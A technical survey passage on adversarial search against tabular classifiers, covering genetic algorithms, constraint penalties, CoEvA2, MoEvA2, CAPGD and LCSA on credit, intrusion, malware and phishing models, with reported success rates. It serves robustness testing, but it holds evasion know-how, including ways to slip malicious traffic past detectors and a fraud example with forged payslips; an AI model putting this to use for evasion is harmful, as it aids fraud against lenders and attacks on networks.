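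Its fitness function was the probability of "normal" given by a voting ensemble of four models: a support vector machine, a decision tree, naive Bayes and nearest neighbours. It did not penalShealize large changes, because nobody inspects network records by eye. Alhajjar and colleagues then tested the altered records on those four models and seven others.

They compared the algorithm with these methods:

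- Random perturbation raises up to 15 random columns, repeats this 250 times per record and keeps the best result.
- Particle swarm optimisation moves 200 candidates through the space of possible records. Each candidate has a velocity, which draws it towards the best record it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found.
- A generative adversarial network learns to produce altered records that pass as normal.

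The table shows the average share of malicious records that the eleven models labelled as normal, and the difference from random perturbation in percentage points.

| Method | NSL-KDD | Difference | UNSW-NB15 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 36.8% | | 5.0% | |
| Random perturbation | 58.3% | | 63.2% | |
| Particle swarm | 57.1% | −1.2 | 63.2% | +0.1 |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.9% | +7.6 | 73.7% | +10.5 |
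| Generative adversarial network | 66.4% | +8.1 | 49.9% | −13.3 |

The genetic algorithm was the only method that clearly beat random perturbation on both datasets. But these averages combine models the search could query with models it had no access to, and the results differ greatly between the two groups.

| Models | Dataset | Genetic algorithm | Random perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four in the fitness function | NSL-KDD | 87.2% | 71.8% |
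| The four in the fitness function | UNSW-NB15 | 84.9% | 55.2% |
| The other seven | NSL-KDD | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| The other seven | UNSW-NB15 | 67.3% | 67.7% |

The genetic algorithm's gain over random changes was 15 and 30 points on the four models in its fitness function, but only 3 points and slightly less than zero on the other seven. Gradient boosting, one of those seven, let through 32.0% of the original NSL-KDD records but only 6.5% after the genetic algorithm altered them. A tester should therefore run the search against the model being tested rather than a substitute.

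Even the genetic algorithm's gain on the four models may be partly due to trying more candidates. For each record, it could score up to 100 candidates in each of 1,000 generations, although it stopped once progress stalled. Random perturbation had 250 attempts, yet on the decision tree for UNSW-NB15 it found adversarial examples for 99.5% of the records, compared with 100% for the genetic algorithm.

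### Sorting candidates without weights

The formulas so far depend on weights that someone has to choose. In the worked generation, raising the penalty per changed column from 0.05 to 0.3 would give mutant A a fitness of 0.001 and the successful child −0.053. The search would then rank mutant A higher, even though it doesn't change the decision.

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) mentions one alternative, optimising a single quantity and setting limits on the others, such as at most three changed columns. Another is non-dominated sorting, the basis of NSGA-II, a well-known genetic algorithm that Deb and colleagues published in 2002. One row dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The rows that no other row dominates form the first front. The program sets these aside, and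 the rows that are now undominated form the second front. It repeats this until every row belongs to a front.

The rows from the worked generation, with one more child added, sort into two fronts. Lower is better in all three of the measures.

| Row | L | P | Distance of prediction from 0.5 | Gower distance | Columns changed | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting row | 2 | 1 | 0.332 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
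| Mutant A | 1 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 1 | 1 |
| Child | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.163 | 2 | 1 |
| Mutant B | 2 | 3 | 0.122 | 0.100 | 1 | 2 |
| Mutant C | 3 | 1 | 0.332 | 0.063 | 1 | 2 |
| Second child | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.263 | 2 | 2 |

Mutant A dominates B and C. The first child dominates the second because the second raises the payment more than necessary. The algorithm fills the next generation from the first front, then the second, and so on, until it has enough rows. If only part of a front fits, it takes the rows that differ most from their neighbours, so that the population stays varied.

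Dandl and colleagues built their counterfactual method, MOC, on NSGA-II. MOC minimises four quantities: the distance of the prediction from the desired range, the Gower distance from the starting row, the number of changed columns, and the Gower distance to the nearest training row. It measures variety by the values in the rows as well as by these four quantities. A tester can also set MOC to move rows with the wrong prediction to the last fronts. Without this setting, the starting row would always stay in the first front, because no other row is at distance zero from it.

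MOC returns every undominated row it has found, which is useful to a tester who wants to explore a region. In a demonstration on German Credit, the search started from a 22-year-old woman who wanted to borrow 5,951 marks over 48 months for a radio or television. The model predicted a 0.41 probability that she was a good risk. MOC found 136 rows, 82 of which had a predicted probability of 0.5 or more. All 82 had a shorter loan, 86% also had a smaller amount, and none had a larger amount. Dandl and colleagues then plotted the prediction over loan length and amount together, with her other values fixed. This plot is an ICE curve for two features at once, and it shows why the search changed those two columns.

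A row can be close to a training row and still be impossible. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, two of the six rows that Dandl and colleagues print lower the blood glucose from 120 to about 3, which nobody could survive. The distance to a training row is averaged over eight columns, so one impossible value adds little to it. Two other genetic attacks, CoEvA2 and MoEvA2, build a table's rules into the search.

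*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) instead proposes comparing candidates lexicographically, which means considering the aims in order of priority. This avoids numerical weights, but somebody still has to choose the order.

### Using ICE curves to choose the first population

Dandl and colleagues also joined ICE curves to the genetic search. A simple first population changes random columns, many of which may have no effect. MOC instead draws the starting row's ICE curve for each column and computes its standard deviation, σ. The probability that a candidate in the first population gets a new value in column j is

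$$P_j = p_{\min} + (p_{\max} - p_{\min})\,\frac{\sigma_j - \min(\sigma)}{\max(\sigma) - \min(\sigma)}.$$

By default, the probabilities run from 0.01 for the flattest curve to 0.99 for the one that varies most. If three columns have standard deviations of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.26, their probabilities are 0.01, 0.34 and 0.99. The curves affect only the first population, and later populations come from crossover and mutation.

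The paper uses two tests to check whether building the first population from ICE curves helps. In the first, an automatic tuning program chose between random and ICE-based first populations while also tuning MOC's other settings. It was allowed 3,000 runs on models for six datasets, and it selected the ICE-based population.

The second test used ten other datasets, with ten starting rows from each and up to five kinds of model. Dandl and colleagues compared MOC with and without ICE curves, and with and without a mutation that draws values to fit the rest of the row. Each version of MOC and a random search had 20 candidates in each of 175 generations, or 3,500 in total.

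They ranked the versions by hypervolume, which *P2CE* (2026) describes as the volume between the undominated solutions and the worst performance. A larger volume means better trade-offs. ICE curves raised the ranking of the first population, the realistic mutation improved the later generations, and the version with both ranked best. Every version of MOC beat random search in every generation, especially on tables with many columns. Unlike the comparison on network traffic, this one gave both searches the same number of candidates, so it is better evidence that a genetic search is worth using.

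The benefit of the ICE curves themselves is harder to measure, because ranks show which version was ahead but not by how much. The comparison is also made per generation, so it doesn't count the queries needed to draw the curves. On the credit-card data, the 230 queries for one row's curves would be enough to evaluate more than eleven generations of 20 candidates. Compared with plain MOC, the version with both changes found rows closer to the starting row and to the training data, but it altered more columns.

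The R package *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2023), which includes MOC, has four ways to create the first population, including the ICE-based method. The others draw values from each column's whole range, draw numbers from within one standard deviation of the starting value, or begin with real rows from the data. Real rows are attractive to a tester because they need no ICE curves and their combinations of values have occurred.

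ICE curves can also steer the search away from a fault. On the second invented scorer, the curves for L and P are both flat. If any other column's curve is not flat, L and P each get a probability of 0.01, and only one candidate in 10,000 in the first population changes both. If every column had a probability of one half, one candidate in four would change both. Pooling the curves of several customers, as in an ICE-guided search, would reduce the problem. Raising the minimum probability to 0.2 would also help, because one candidate in 25 would then change both columns.

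## How well does genetic search work when rows must obey real-world rules?

A genetic algorithm constrained only to make small changes can still produce a row for a patient with a fatal blood glucose level, or for a loan whose monthly instalment doesn't match its amount. To prevent this, researchers build the table's rules into the search. In their experiments, genetic search found rows that obey hundreds of rules and still change a model's prediction. It also worked on tree models. When the model is a neural network and the table has few rules, a newer gradient method finds about as many such rows in a small fraction of the time.

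### Kinds of rule

| Kind | Example from a loan table | How a search can obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed column | An applicant can't change the risk grade that the lender assigned | Never mutate the column |
| Allowed codes | The loan runs for 36 or 60 months | Draw new values only from the list |
| Range | The interest rate lies between the lowest and highest in the data | Move a value outside the range back to the nearest limit |
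| Relation between columns | The amount, interest rate and term determine the monthly instalment | Penalise rows that break the rule, or recalculate the instalment |

Codes, ranges and relations describe which rows can exist, while fixed columns describe what the person altering the row is able to change.

Relations, the rules that involve several columns, are the hardest to satisfy because a harmless-looking change to one column can break them. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) wrote rules for four public datasets. The table of loans from Lending Club, an American lender, has 19 fixed columns, 94 range limits and 10 relations. The table of network traffic, CTU-13, has 324 fixed columns and 360 relations, such as a limit of 1,500 bytes per packet.

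*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) writes each rule in a general form, as an inequality g(x) ≤ b. The attack searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction without breaking any rule. An equation can be written as two inequalities, one in each direction.

### From a rule to a penalty

Two rules from the Lending Club data show how this works in practice. Let T be the term of the loan in months, L the amount, R the monthly interest rate and I the monthly instalment. The term rule, an example in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), also covers the applicant's accounts:

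$$(T = 36 \ \text{ or } \ T = 60) \quad \text{and} \quad A_{\text{open}} \le A_{\text{total}}.$$

The instalment rule is the standard formula for a loan with equal monthly payments:

$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}.$$

A yes-or-no check of these rules would give a search no direction, because an instalment that is wrong by one dollar fails just like one that is wrong by a thousand. A penalty solves this. It is zero when the rule holds and grows as the row moves further from obeying it. Simonetto and colleagues build penalties piece by piece:

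| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a = b | the absolute difference, \|a − b\| |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is a tiny number |
| a is one of several values | the distance to the nearest of them |
| both A and B | the sum of the two penalties |
| either A or B | the smaller of the two penalties |

For the two loan rules, this gives

$$\min(|T-36|,\, |T-60|) + \max(0,\, A_{\text{open}} - A_{\text{total}})$$

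and

$$\left| \, I - \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1} \, \right|.$$

Suppose an applicant borrows $10,000 for 36 months at 1% a month and has 8 open accounts out of 20. The correct instalment is $332.14.

| Change to the row | Penalty for the term rule | Penalty for the instalment rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Term of 48 months | 12 | 68.80 |
| Term of 60 months | 0 | 109.70 |
| Term of 60 months, instalment of $222.44 | 0 | 0 |
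| 22 open accounts | 2 | 0 |

A 60-month term is a valid code, but the row is still impossible until the instalment changes too. The table also shows why penalties need a common scale. In raw units, an instalment that is off by $110 would count 55 times as much as an account total that is too high by two.

Penalties are also a cheap way to test the rules on the real rows, which should all score zero.

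### How GeCo declares its rules

GeCo, a program by Schleich, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *GeCo*, uses a genetic algorithm to find counterfactual explanations. The user writes the rules in a small language called PLAF, in which x is the starting row and x_cf the altered one:

```
PLAF x_cf.age >= x.age
PLAF IF x_cf.education > x.education
     THEN x_cf.age > x.age + 4
PLAF x_cf.gender = x.gender
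GROUP education, income
```

The applicant's age can't decrease, and it must increase by more than four years if their education level rises. Their gender can't change. The last line allows only combinations of education and income that occur in the data.

The two rules about age describe how one person can change, so they make sense for advice to a refused applicant. A tester who treats the altered row as a different customer should leave them out, because a younger customer with a better degree could exist.

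Users of GeCo are encouraged to write rules without circular dependencies, so that it can set the columns in order instead of generating rows at random and throwing most of them away. GeCo also saves time when it has access to the model's code. If a group of candidates differs from the starting row only in age, for example, GeCo reduces a decision tree to its comparisons on age. Together with a more compact way of storing candidates, this made GeCo up to five times faster.

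### CoEvA2 on a bank's overdraft model

In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) tested a genetic search on a real credit system. BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, uses a random forest of 500 trees to decide whether to approve an overdraft. The forest classifies about 80% of the test requests correctly. It takes 46 columns as input, and the researchers assumed that an attacker could change 16 of them.

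The first tests used three existing attacks. One flips the comparisons in each tree until the prediction changes, and the other two, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, ran on a neural network trained to imitate the forest. The tree attack changed the prediction for 75% of the requests, PGD for 17% and Carlini–Wagner for 80%, but none of the altered rows obeyed the bank's rules.

Their own method, CoEvA2, gives each candidate a score that combines four aims, where lower is better:

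$$2\,p(x') + \lVert x' - x \rVert_2 + \frac{100}{\text{amount}} + 1000 \times \text{average penalty}.$$

Here p is the predicted probability that the request belongs in the "refuse" class. The search uses rescaled versions of the amount and the penalties. The weights come from the bank's priorities. Breaking a rule carries the heaviest penalty, and a large overdraft matters more than a small change to the row because it would cost the bank more money.

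The researchers started from 4,000 requests that the forest had correctly refused, and ran CoEvA2 on each with 40 candidates for 10,000 generations. For 8.45% of these requests, it found rows that obeyed the rules, were approved and had a requested amount above 1,000 units of currency. It found more than 13,000 such rows, or about 38 per successful starting request. That is close to the whole population of 40, so many of the rows may be near-copies of each other.

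The run took about 24 days on six processor cores, or nearly nine minutes per starting row. Much of this time was probably unnecessary, because on the successful starting rows the candidates satisfied the rules after about 100 generations and reached the largest permitted overdraft within 200.

Ghamizi and colleagues also ran the search with some of the aims removed. The table shows the percentage of starting rows for which each version succeeded.

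| Aims in the score | Obeys the rules | Changes the prediction | Does both | Does both, for over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| Without distance | 0% | 31.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Without amount | 100% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rules only | 0% | 57.2% | 0% | 0% |

CoEvA2 never found a valid row when its only objective was to satisfy the rules. It fills its first population with random values in the 16 columns, and without a penalty for distance from the starting row, the candidates stayed far from any valid row. Staying near the starting row helps because that row obeys every rule.

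The researchers concluded that all four aims are necessary, which is true for a thief who wants a large overdraft. A tester would do slightly better without the aim for the overdraft amount, because the search found valid rows with a changed prediction for 18.8% of requests without it and 17.2% with it.

The average distance between the original and changed rows was about 0.9, nearly the full range of one column, since each column runs from 0 to 1. A request changed this much might deserve approval. The bank's staff verified many of the rows, which is more than most studies of this kind offer, but the paper doesn't report how many or what they checked.

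Finally, the researchers retrained the forest on 4,000 of the rows, labelled as requests to refuse. When they ran CoEvA2 again from 4,000 new requests, it found no valid adversarial rows. The new forest therefore resists the same search with the same settings, but it might not resist a different one. The researchers don't report whether the retrained forest still handled ordinary requests as well as before.

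### Two methods built on the same penalties

CoEvA2's weights suit one bank. Simonetto and colleagues built two methods, one using gradients and one using a genetic algorithm, designed to work on any table once someone had written down its rules.

Constrained projected gradient descent (C-PGD) is PGD with the penalties subtracted from the loss. It looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that maximises

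$$L(x+\delta,\, y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x+\delta).$$

Each step follows the sign of this expression's slope. The penalties for some rules are unsuitable for this, so a repair step then adjusts the row to satisfy those rules.

MoEvA2, which later papers call MOEVA, keeps the aims apart. For a row that the model puts in the unwanted class, such as a refused loan, it minimises three quantities:

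$$g_1 = f(x'), \qquad g_2 = \lVert x' - x \rVert, \qquad g_3 = \sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x').$$

A candidate succeeds if g₁ is below the decision threshold, g₂ is at most ε and g₃ is zero. MoEvA2 ranks candidates by non-dominated sorting, so the three objectives don't need weights. Its first population consists of copies of the starting row, which worked better than random rows in early trials. Mutation keeps codes valid, values within range and fixed columns unchanged, so the penalties only have to enforce relations between columns.

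The success rates below count only rows that obey every rule, stay within the distance limit and change the prediction. The attacks that ignore rules are PGD for the neural networks and the tree-flipping attack for the forests.

| Model | Dataset | Starting rows | Attack that ignores rules | C-PGD | MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Lending Club | 4,000 | 0% | 9.9% | 97.5% |
| Neural network | CTU-13 network traffic | 389 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
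| Random forest | Lending Club | 4,000 | 0% | – | 41.5% |
| Random forest | CTU-13 network traffic | 389 | 0% | – | 5.4% |
| Random forest | Malware files | 1,308 | 0% | – | 39.3% |
| Random forest | Phishing web addresses | 1,129 | 8.5% | – | 31.9% |

On the neural networks, the genetic search worked far better than the gradient method. It reached an 84% success rate on the Lending Club network in only 12 generations.

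MoEvA2's results on the forests were much weaker, probably because many mutations leave a forest's prediction unchanged, so the search has no basis for choosing among them. The malware forest was also difficult because MoEvA2 could change the prediction for every file and could obey the rules for every file, but did both at once for only 39.3% of them.

These success rates don't measure how often the models are wrong. Both Lending Club models have a mediocre AUC of 0.72, and a better score may well be correct for a valid row with a smaller loan amount.

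Retraining was also less reliable than at the bank, where no attacks succeeded afterward. Retraining on rows from MoEvA2 cut its success rate on the Lending Club forest from 41.5% to 3.9%, but on the malware forest only from 39.3% to 37.7%. On the neural networks, the rate fell from 100% to 0.8% for network traffic and from 97.5% to 85.2% for loans. Other testers should therefore not expect retraining to stop every attack, as it did at the bank.

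### Why gradients struggle to satisfy both aims

A made-up table with three columns shows the conflict. Two columns, a and b, are loan amounts, and the third, s, is their total. The starting row obeys the rule a + b = s. Suppose the model's loss rises by 0.4 for each unit of a and by 0.1 for each unit of b, and falls by 0.3 for each unit of s. With a step size of 0.1, C-PGD would move as follows:

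| Step | Slopes for a, b and s | Changes to a, b and s | a + b − s afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.1, −0.3 | +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.6, −0.9, 0.7 | −0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | 0 |

The penalty is zero at the start, so the first step follows the loss alone and breaks the rule. The penalty then outweighs the loss, and the second step returns to the starting row. The method would keep switching between this row and an invalid one. Smaller steps would shrink the swings but keep them on the same line.

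Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 is a better move because it leaves the total unchanged and increases the loss by 0.03. C-PGD doesn't find it because the sign function moves every column by the same amount, in a direction that either increases the loss or reduces the penalty.

Fixing the total afterwards doesn't help here. If the tester recalculates s after the first step, the row becomes valid, but the loss is 0.01 lower than at the start. Simonetto and colleagues had a similar problem when they ran ordinary PGD and then used a solver to find the nearest valid row. On the network traffic data, the solver always produced a valid row, but the model classified every one correctly.

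With 360 relations, the conflict gets worse because each relation adds a slope, and many of these slopes point in different directions. A genetic algorithm avoids this conflict by keeping a varied population. Some candidates can obey the rules while others come close to changing the prediction, and crossover can combine them. Exact equations are still hard to satisfy by random mutation, so it makes sense to recalculate columns such as totals or instalments after every mutation.

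### Constrained Adaptive Attack: gradients first, then genetic search

Part of C-PGD's failure was due to its design. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues published an improved version called CAPGD, with four changes:

- It halves the step size when progress stalls, instead of following a fixed schedule.
- Each step keeps some of the direction of the previous one.
- It starts twice, from the original row and from a random point nearby.
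- After each step, it recalculates any column that an equation determines.

On the Lending Club data, where several columns depend on others, the attack lowered the networks' average accuracy to 18% with recalculation and to 30% without it.

Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every starting row, then runs MoEvA2 only on the rows where CAPGD failed. The researchers tested it on five neural-network architectures for tabular data, including TabNet and TabTransformer. CAPGD took 10 steps per row, and MoEvA2 ran for 100 generations with 100 new candidates in each.

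The table shows the five networks' average accuracy on the attacked rows. A prediction counts as correct if the attack fails or produces a row that breaks a rule, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Dataset | No attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web addresses | 93.4% | 34.3% | 34.8% | 27.6% |
| Lending Club | 67.7% | 18.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% |
| Intensive-care survival | 76.5% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 45.2% |
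| CTU-13 network traffic | 95.9% | 95.9% | 65.1% | 65.1% |

The running times, again averaged over the five networks, were very different:

| Dataset | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web addresses | 3 s | 95 s | 44 s |
| Lending Club | 3 s | 70 s | 37 s |
| Intensive-care survival | 3 s | 61 s | 45 s |
| CTU-13 network traffic | 6 s | 113 s | 128 s |

On three of the four datasets, the gradient method did about as well as the genetic search (MoEvA2) or better, and it was at least 20 times faster. The two methods succeeded on different rows, so CAA, which combines them, did better than either. On the Lending Club data, CAA succeeded on 81% of the rows the networks had classified correctly, in about half the time MoEvA2 needed.

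CAPGD found no adversarial examples in the network traffic data, and running it first only made CAA slower. Simonetto and colleagues investigated this by attacking the same networks with only some of the rules enforced. The table shows the results of CAPGD's attacks on two of the five networks, TabNet and VIME.

| Rules in force | TabNet accuracy | VIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The 34 limits on packet size | 31.4% | 0% |
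| A tenth of the 324 inequalities between traffic statistics | 43.0% | 11.3% |
| Half of those inequalities | 84.5% | 93.2% |
| All 324 inequalities | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| A single equation that links 90 columns | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| All 360 relations | 96.1% | 95.1% |

The gradient method could handle a few dozen simple rules but failed when a single equation involved 90 columns. With all 360 relations enforced, the genetic search MoEvA2 still reduced TabNet's accuracy to zero and VIME's to 40.8%.

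More generations can make the genetic search much stronger. On the network traffic data, a neural network called RLN was still 94.0% accurate after 100 generations, but 24.1% after 200 and 0% after 1,000. A tester who stopped at 100 might have concluded that RLN was robust. Two other models, TabTransformer and STG, kept almost all their accuracy even after 1,000 generations.

Running more generations can also lose good rows. On TabTransformer with the Lending Club data, the attack got slightly weaker between 100 and 1,000 generations. Simonetto and colleagues think that MoEvA2 found valid rows and later discarded them, because every candidate was on the first front and it couldn't keep them all. A population ten times as large prevented this, but took 3.4 times as long. Saving every successful row as soon as it appears would be faster.

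### Results on tree models

The comparison between CAPGD and MoEvA2 covers only neural networks, since CAPGD needs gradients. In an appendix, Simonetto and colleagues tested random forests and XGBoost models. They ran MoEvA2 directly on each tree model, and they also tried rows that had successfully attacked the neural networks, reporting whichever network gave the strongest result.

| Dataset | Model | No attack | MoEvA2 on the trees | Rows from neural networks |
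|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web addresses | Random forest | 96.2% | 52.7% | 72.4% |
| Phishing web addresses | XGBoost | 97.4% | 27.3% | 46.7% |
| Lending Club | Random forest | 64.3% | 22.3% | 5.3% |
| Lending Club | XGBoost | 68.3% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Intensive-care survival | Random forest | 52.2% | 5.2% | 14.1% |
| Intensive-care survival | XGBoost | 80.4% | 38.0% | 60.7% |
| CTU-13 network traffic | Random forest | 95.6% | 92.2% | 95.0% |
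| CTU-13 network traffic | XGBoost | 97.3% | 76.3% | 97.1% |

The direct search was stronger in seven of the eight cases. The exception was the Lending Club forest, where rows from a neural network were far more effective. This suggests 100 generations were not enough there, because effective rows existed and the genetic search missed them. If neural-network rows are already available, testing each one on a tree model takes one query.

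Genetic search is therefore worth its computing time on tree models, and on neural networks whose input columns are linked by many rules or by equations that each involve many columns. For a neural network with a few simple rules, a tester should run the gradient method first and use genetic search on the rows where that fails.

### Carrying a change through to other columns

All of these methods need somebody to write down the rules. This is manageable for an instalment formula but harder for looser relations, such as the link between income and spending. In *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose learning the relations from the data. They argue that when an attack changes one column, the columns that depend on it should change too.

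Their method, LCSA, first trains an ensemble of models that estimate which columns depend on which, and predict each column from the columns it depends on (its parents). The attack then changes column j by

$$\delta_j = \nu_j + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[ f_j^{(m)}(\tilde{x}_{\text{parents}}) - f_j^{(m)}(x_{\text{parents}}) \right],$$

where ν is the change that the attack chooses for the column itself. The rest is the average change in the column's predicted value, over the M models, after its parents have changed.

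In one of the researchers' artificial datasets, x₂ is twice x₁, and x₃ is x₂ plus half of x₁, apart from a little noise. If the attack raises x₁ by 0.1, LCSA should also raise x₂ by 0.2 and x₃ by 0.25. GeCo's rule about education and age has a similar purpose, but the user has to supply the relation.

LCSA uses gradients to choose the changes and rejects rows that are too unlikely under the learned relations. On the artificial dataset, CAPGD lowered accuracy to 8.3% and LCSA lowered it to 13.9%, but CAPGD's rows were about eleven times further than LCSA's from obeying the true formulas.

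Zhou and colleagues tested the same five neural-network designs on five real datasets with two distance measures, for a total of 50 comparisons. They report that LCSA was the strongest attack in 45 of them. In four of those 45, no attack changed any prediction, so LCSA beat all the others in 41.

The comparison also puts the other attacks at a disadvantage, because a row counted as valid only if it was likely enough under LCSA's own learned relations. The other methods were not designed to meet that condition. The effect on MoEvA2 shows in a comparison with the 2024 experiments, which used the same network designs and distance limit. The figures are again average accuracies over the five networks.

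| Dataset | MoEvA2 in 2024, written rules | MoEvA2 in 2026, learned relations | LCSA, learned relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web addresses | 34.8% | 69.5% | 10.0% |
| Lending Club | 18.4% | 43.0% | 11.8% |
| Intensive-care survival | 53.8% | 62.0% | 40.2% |
| CTU-13 network traffic | 65.1% | 80.1% | 60.1% |

A fairer test would have MoEvA2 minimise a fourth quantity, how far a row departs from the learned relations. These relations are also approximate, so a row can be likely under them and still have an instalment that is a few dollars off, which a bank's software would reject.

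A separate anomaly detector, trained on ordinary rows, gives better evidence that LCSA's rows are realistic. It flagged 10.3% of LCSA's successful rows on the Lending Club data, compared with 26.5% of MoEvA2's. On the network traffic data, it flagged 52.9% of LCSA's and 70.2% of MoEvA2's.

LCSA can't attack trees directly, so in 2026 Zhou and colleagues created rows by attacking TabNet and tested them on two boosted-tree models that detect phishing addresses. XGBoost's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 32.4% on rows from LCSA and to 37.1% on rows from MoEvA2. This comparison leaves out MoEvA2's main advantage, its ability to search the tree model itself. When Simonetto and colleagues did that on the same dataset in 2024, XGBoost's accuracy fell to 27.3%, although their rows had to obey written rules instead of learned relations. The 2026 results therefore don't show that a tester with a tree model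 should give up genetic search.

Neither set of five networks includes a tabular foundation model such as TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions on new tables. MoEvA2 could attack such a model without any changes, since it needs only the model's predictions, but the success rates above are weak evidence of how often it would succeed.

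## Do the regions these searches find cause failures after deployment?

A search can produce thousands of rows on which a model's predictions look wrong, but these matter in practice only if similar rows appear after deployment. The evidence that they do is mixed. Models with equal test scores can behave very differently on altered data, which supports the case for searching. But in a comparison of 15 tabular datasets, the largest drops in accuracy accompanied changes in how common each outcome was, which can happen without any unusual rows.

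### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument has three steps:

1. A bank usually tests a model on rows held out at random from the data it collected for training. A sparse region, a part of the input space with few or no training rows, is therefore just as sparse in the test set.
2. The model still makes predictions there, and nothing in the output shows how few rows support them. The two-tree loan model gives an applicant with two open loans a 0.27 probability of default at an income of €30,000, and the same at €30 million.
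3. After deployment, something sends rows into the region. The bank's customers may change, a data feed may break, or applicants may learn which answers get them a loan.

Suppose a sparse region contains 0.1% of all rows, and the model is wrong on 60% of these and 15% of the rest. Hall's test set of 9,054 credit card customers would contain about nine rows from the region, and the model would get five or six of them wrong. The table shows what happens if the region's share grows after deployment.

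| Share of rows in the region | Overall error | Share of all errors that are in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15.0% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 15.5% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 17.3% | 17.4% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 50.0% |

In the test set, the region adds 0.045 percentage points to the overall error rate. The standard error of that rate over 9,054 rows is about 0.4 points, so the effect would be too small to detect. Even a tester who looked only at the region's nine rows and found five errors could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the region's error rate was between 21% and 86%.

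An error rate of 60% is a pessimistic assumption, though. A coin toss gets a yes-or-no outcome wrong half the time, so the model would have to be systematically wrong in the region, not just short of data. At the highest repayment codes in Hall's data, about half of the customers repaid. Any model that used only that code would be wrong about half the time because of real uncertainty about the customers.

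The missing-value fault in Hall's model gives a more realistic figure. Suppose a broken feed deleted the latest repayment status for 5% of customers, and the bank then approved nearly all of them. The error rate on those rows would approach 22%, the share of customers who default, and the overall error rate would rise from 15.0% to about 15.4%. The bank might not notice such a small increase for months, while lending to many late payers it would otherwise refuse.

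### Odd, wrong, or likely to arrive

The argument combines three questions that need different evidence.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the prediction odd? | Search for it, and show the row to someone who knows the subject |
| Is the prediction wrong? | Collect outcomes for real rows like it, or make a change that can't affect the outcome, such as deleting a field |
| Will such rows arrive? | Check how close the row is to real ones, find out how the data feeds can fail, or work out what an applicant would gain |

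A search directly answers only the question about oddness. The other two questions are hardest to answer for the rows that matter most to the argument, because a region with no real customers has no outcomes to compare with the predictions. In a region with many customers, outcomes show whether the model is wrong, but an ordinary test would probably have revealed the problem already.

### Could the row occur?

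*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways to keep altered rows realistic and to measure how realistic they are. An altered row should be coherent, meaning that its columns still fit together. Like the LCSA attack, the proposed method updates the columns that depend on a changed column, in this case using regression models. This works only if the dependencies aren't circular.

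They then check each altered row with an anomaly detector. An ordinary detector compares the row with all the real data, but theirs compares it with real rows of the class that the model predicts. Suppose a bank has records of 8,000 customers who repaid and 2,000 who defaulted, and that 5 of those who repaid and 200 of those who defaulted missed three payments in a row. That is about 2% of all customers, so an ordinary detector might not flag a row with three missed payments. But if the model predicts that this customer will repay, their detector compares the row with the customers who repaid. Only 5 in 8,000 of them, or 0.06%, missed three payments in a row, so the row stands out.

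Another check uses SHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values, to see which columns contributed to the prediction. If approvals normally depend on repayment history, an approval that depends mainly on the applicant's email domain would be suspicious.

Itzhakev and colleagues designed these checks to measure how easily a defender could detect an attack. They are also useful to a tester, because when a row resembles past defaulters but the model predicts repayment, the prediction may well be wrong. They are less useful for forecasting which rows will arrive. The deployment argument concerns rows that are unusual now but common later, and a detector trained on past data can show only that they are unusual now. A tester should therefore reject only the rows that break a feature constraint, not every anomaly.

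### Would anyone produce it?

When applicants can change their own data, their incentives are better evidence of which rows they will submit than past frequencies are. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that the size of a change to a row is a poor guide to whether somebody would make it. Their example is a fraudster who raises a transaction from $200 to $2,000. The change is easy to see, but if the payment gets through, it is worth far more to the fraudster than a payment of $201.

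They define the utility of an altered row x* as the gain from a successful attack minus the cost of the changes:

$$u(x^*) = g(x^*) - c(x, x^*).$$

An attacker uses a row only if it changes the decision and its utility is at least a margin τ, the smallest profit the attacker would accept. Suppose a bank has refused a €5,000 loan to someone who doesn't intend to repay it, and a search finds three rows that the bank's model would approve.

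| Change | Cost | Gain | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new email address | €1 | €5,000 | €4,999 |
| A forged payslip | €400 | €5,000 | €4,600 |
| Paying off €6,000 of other debts | €6,000 | €5,000 | −€1,000 |

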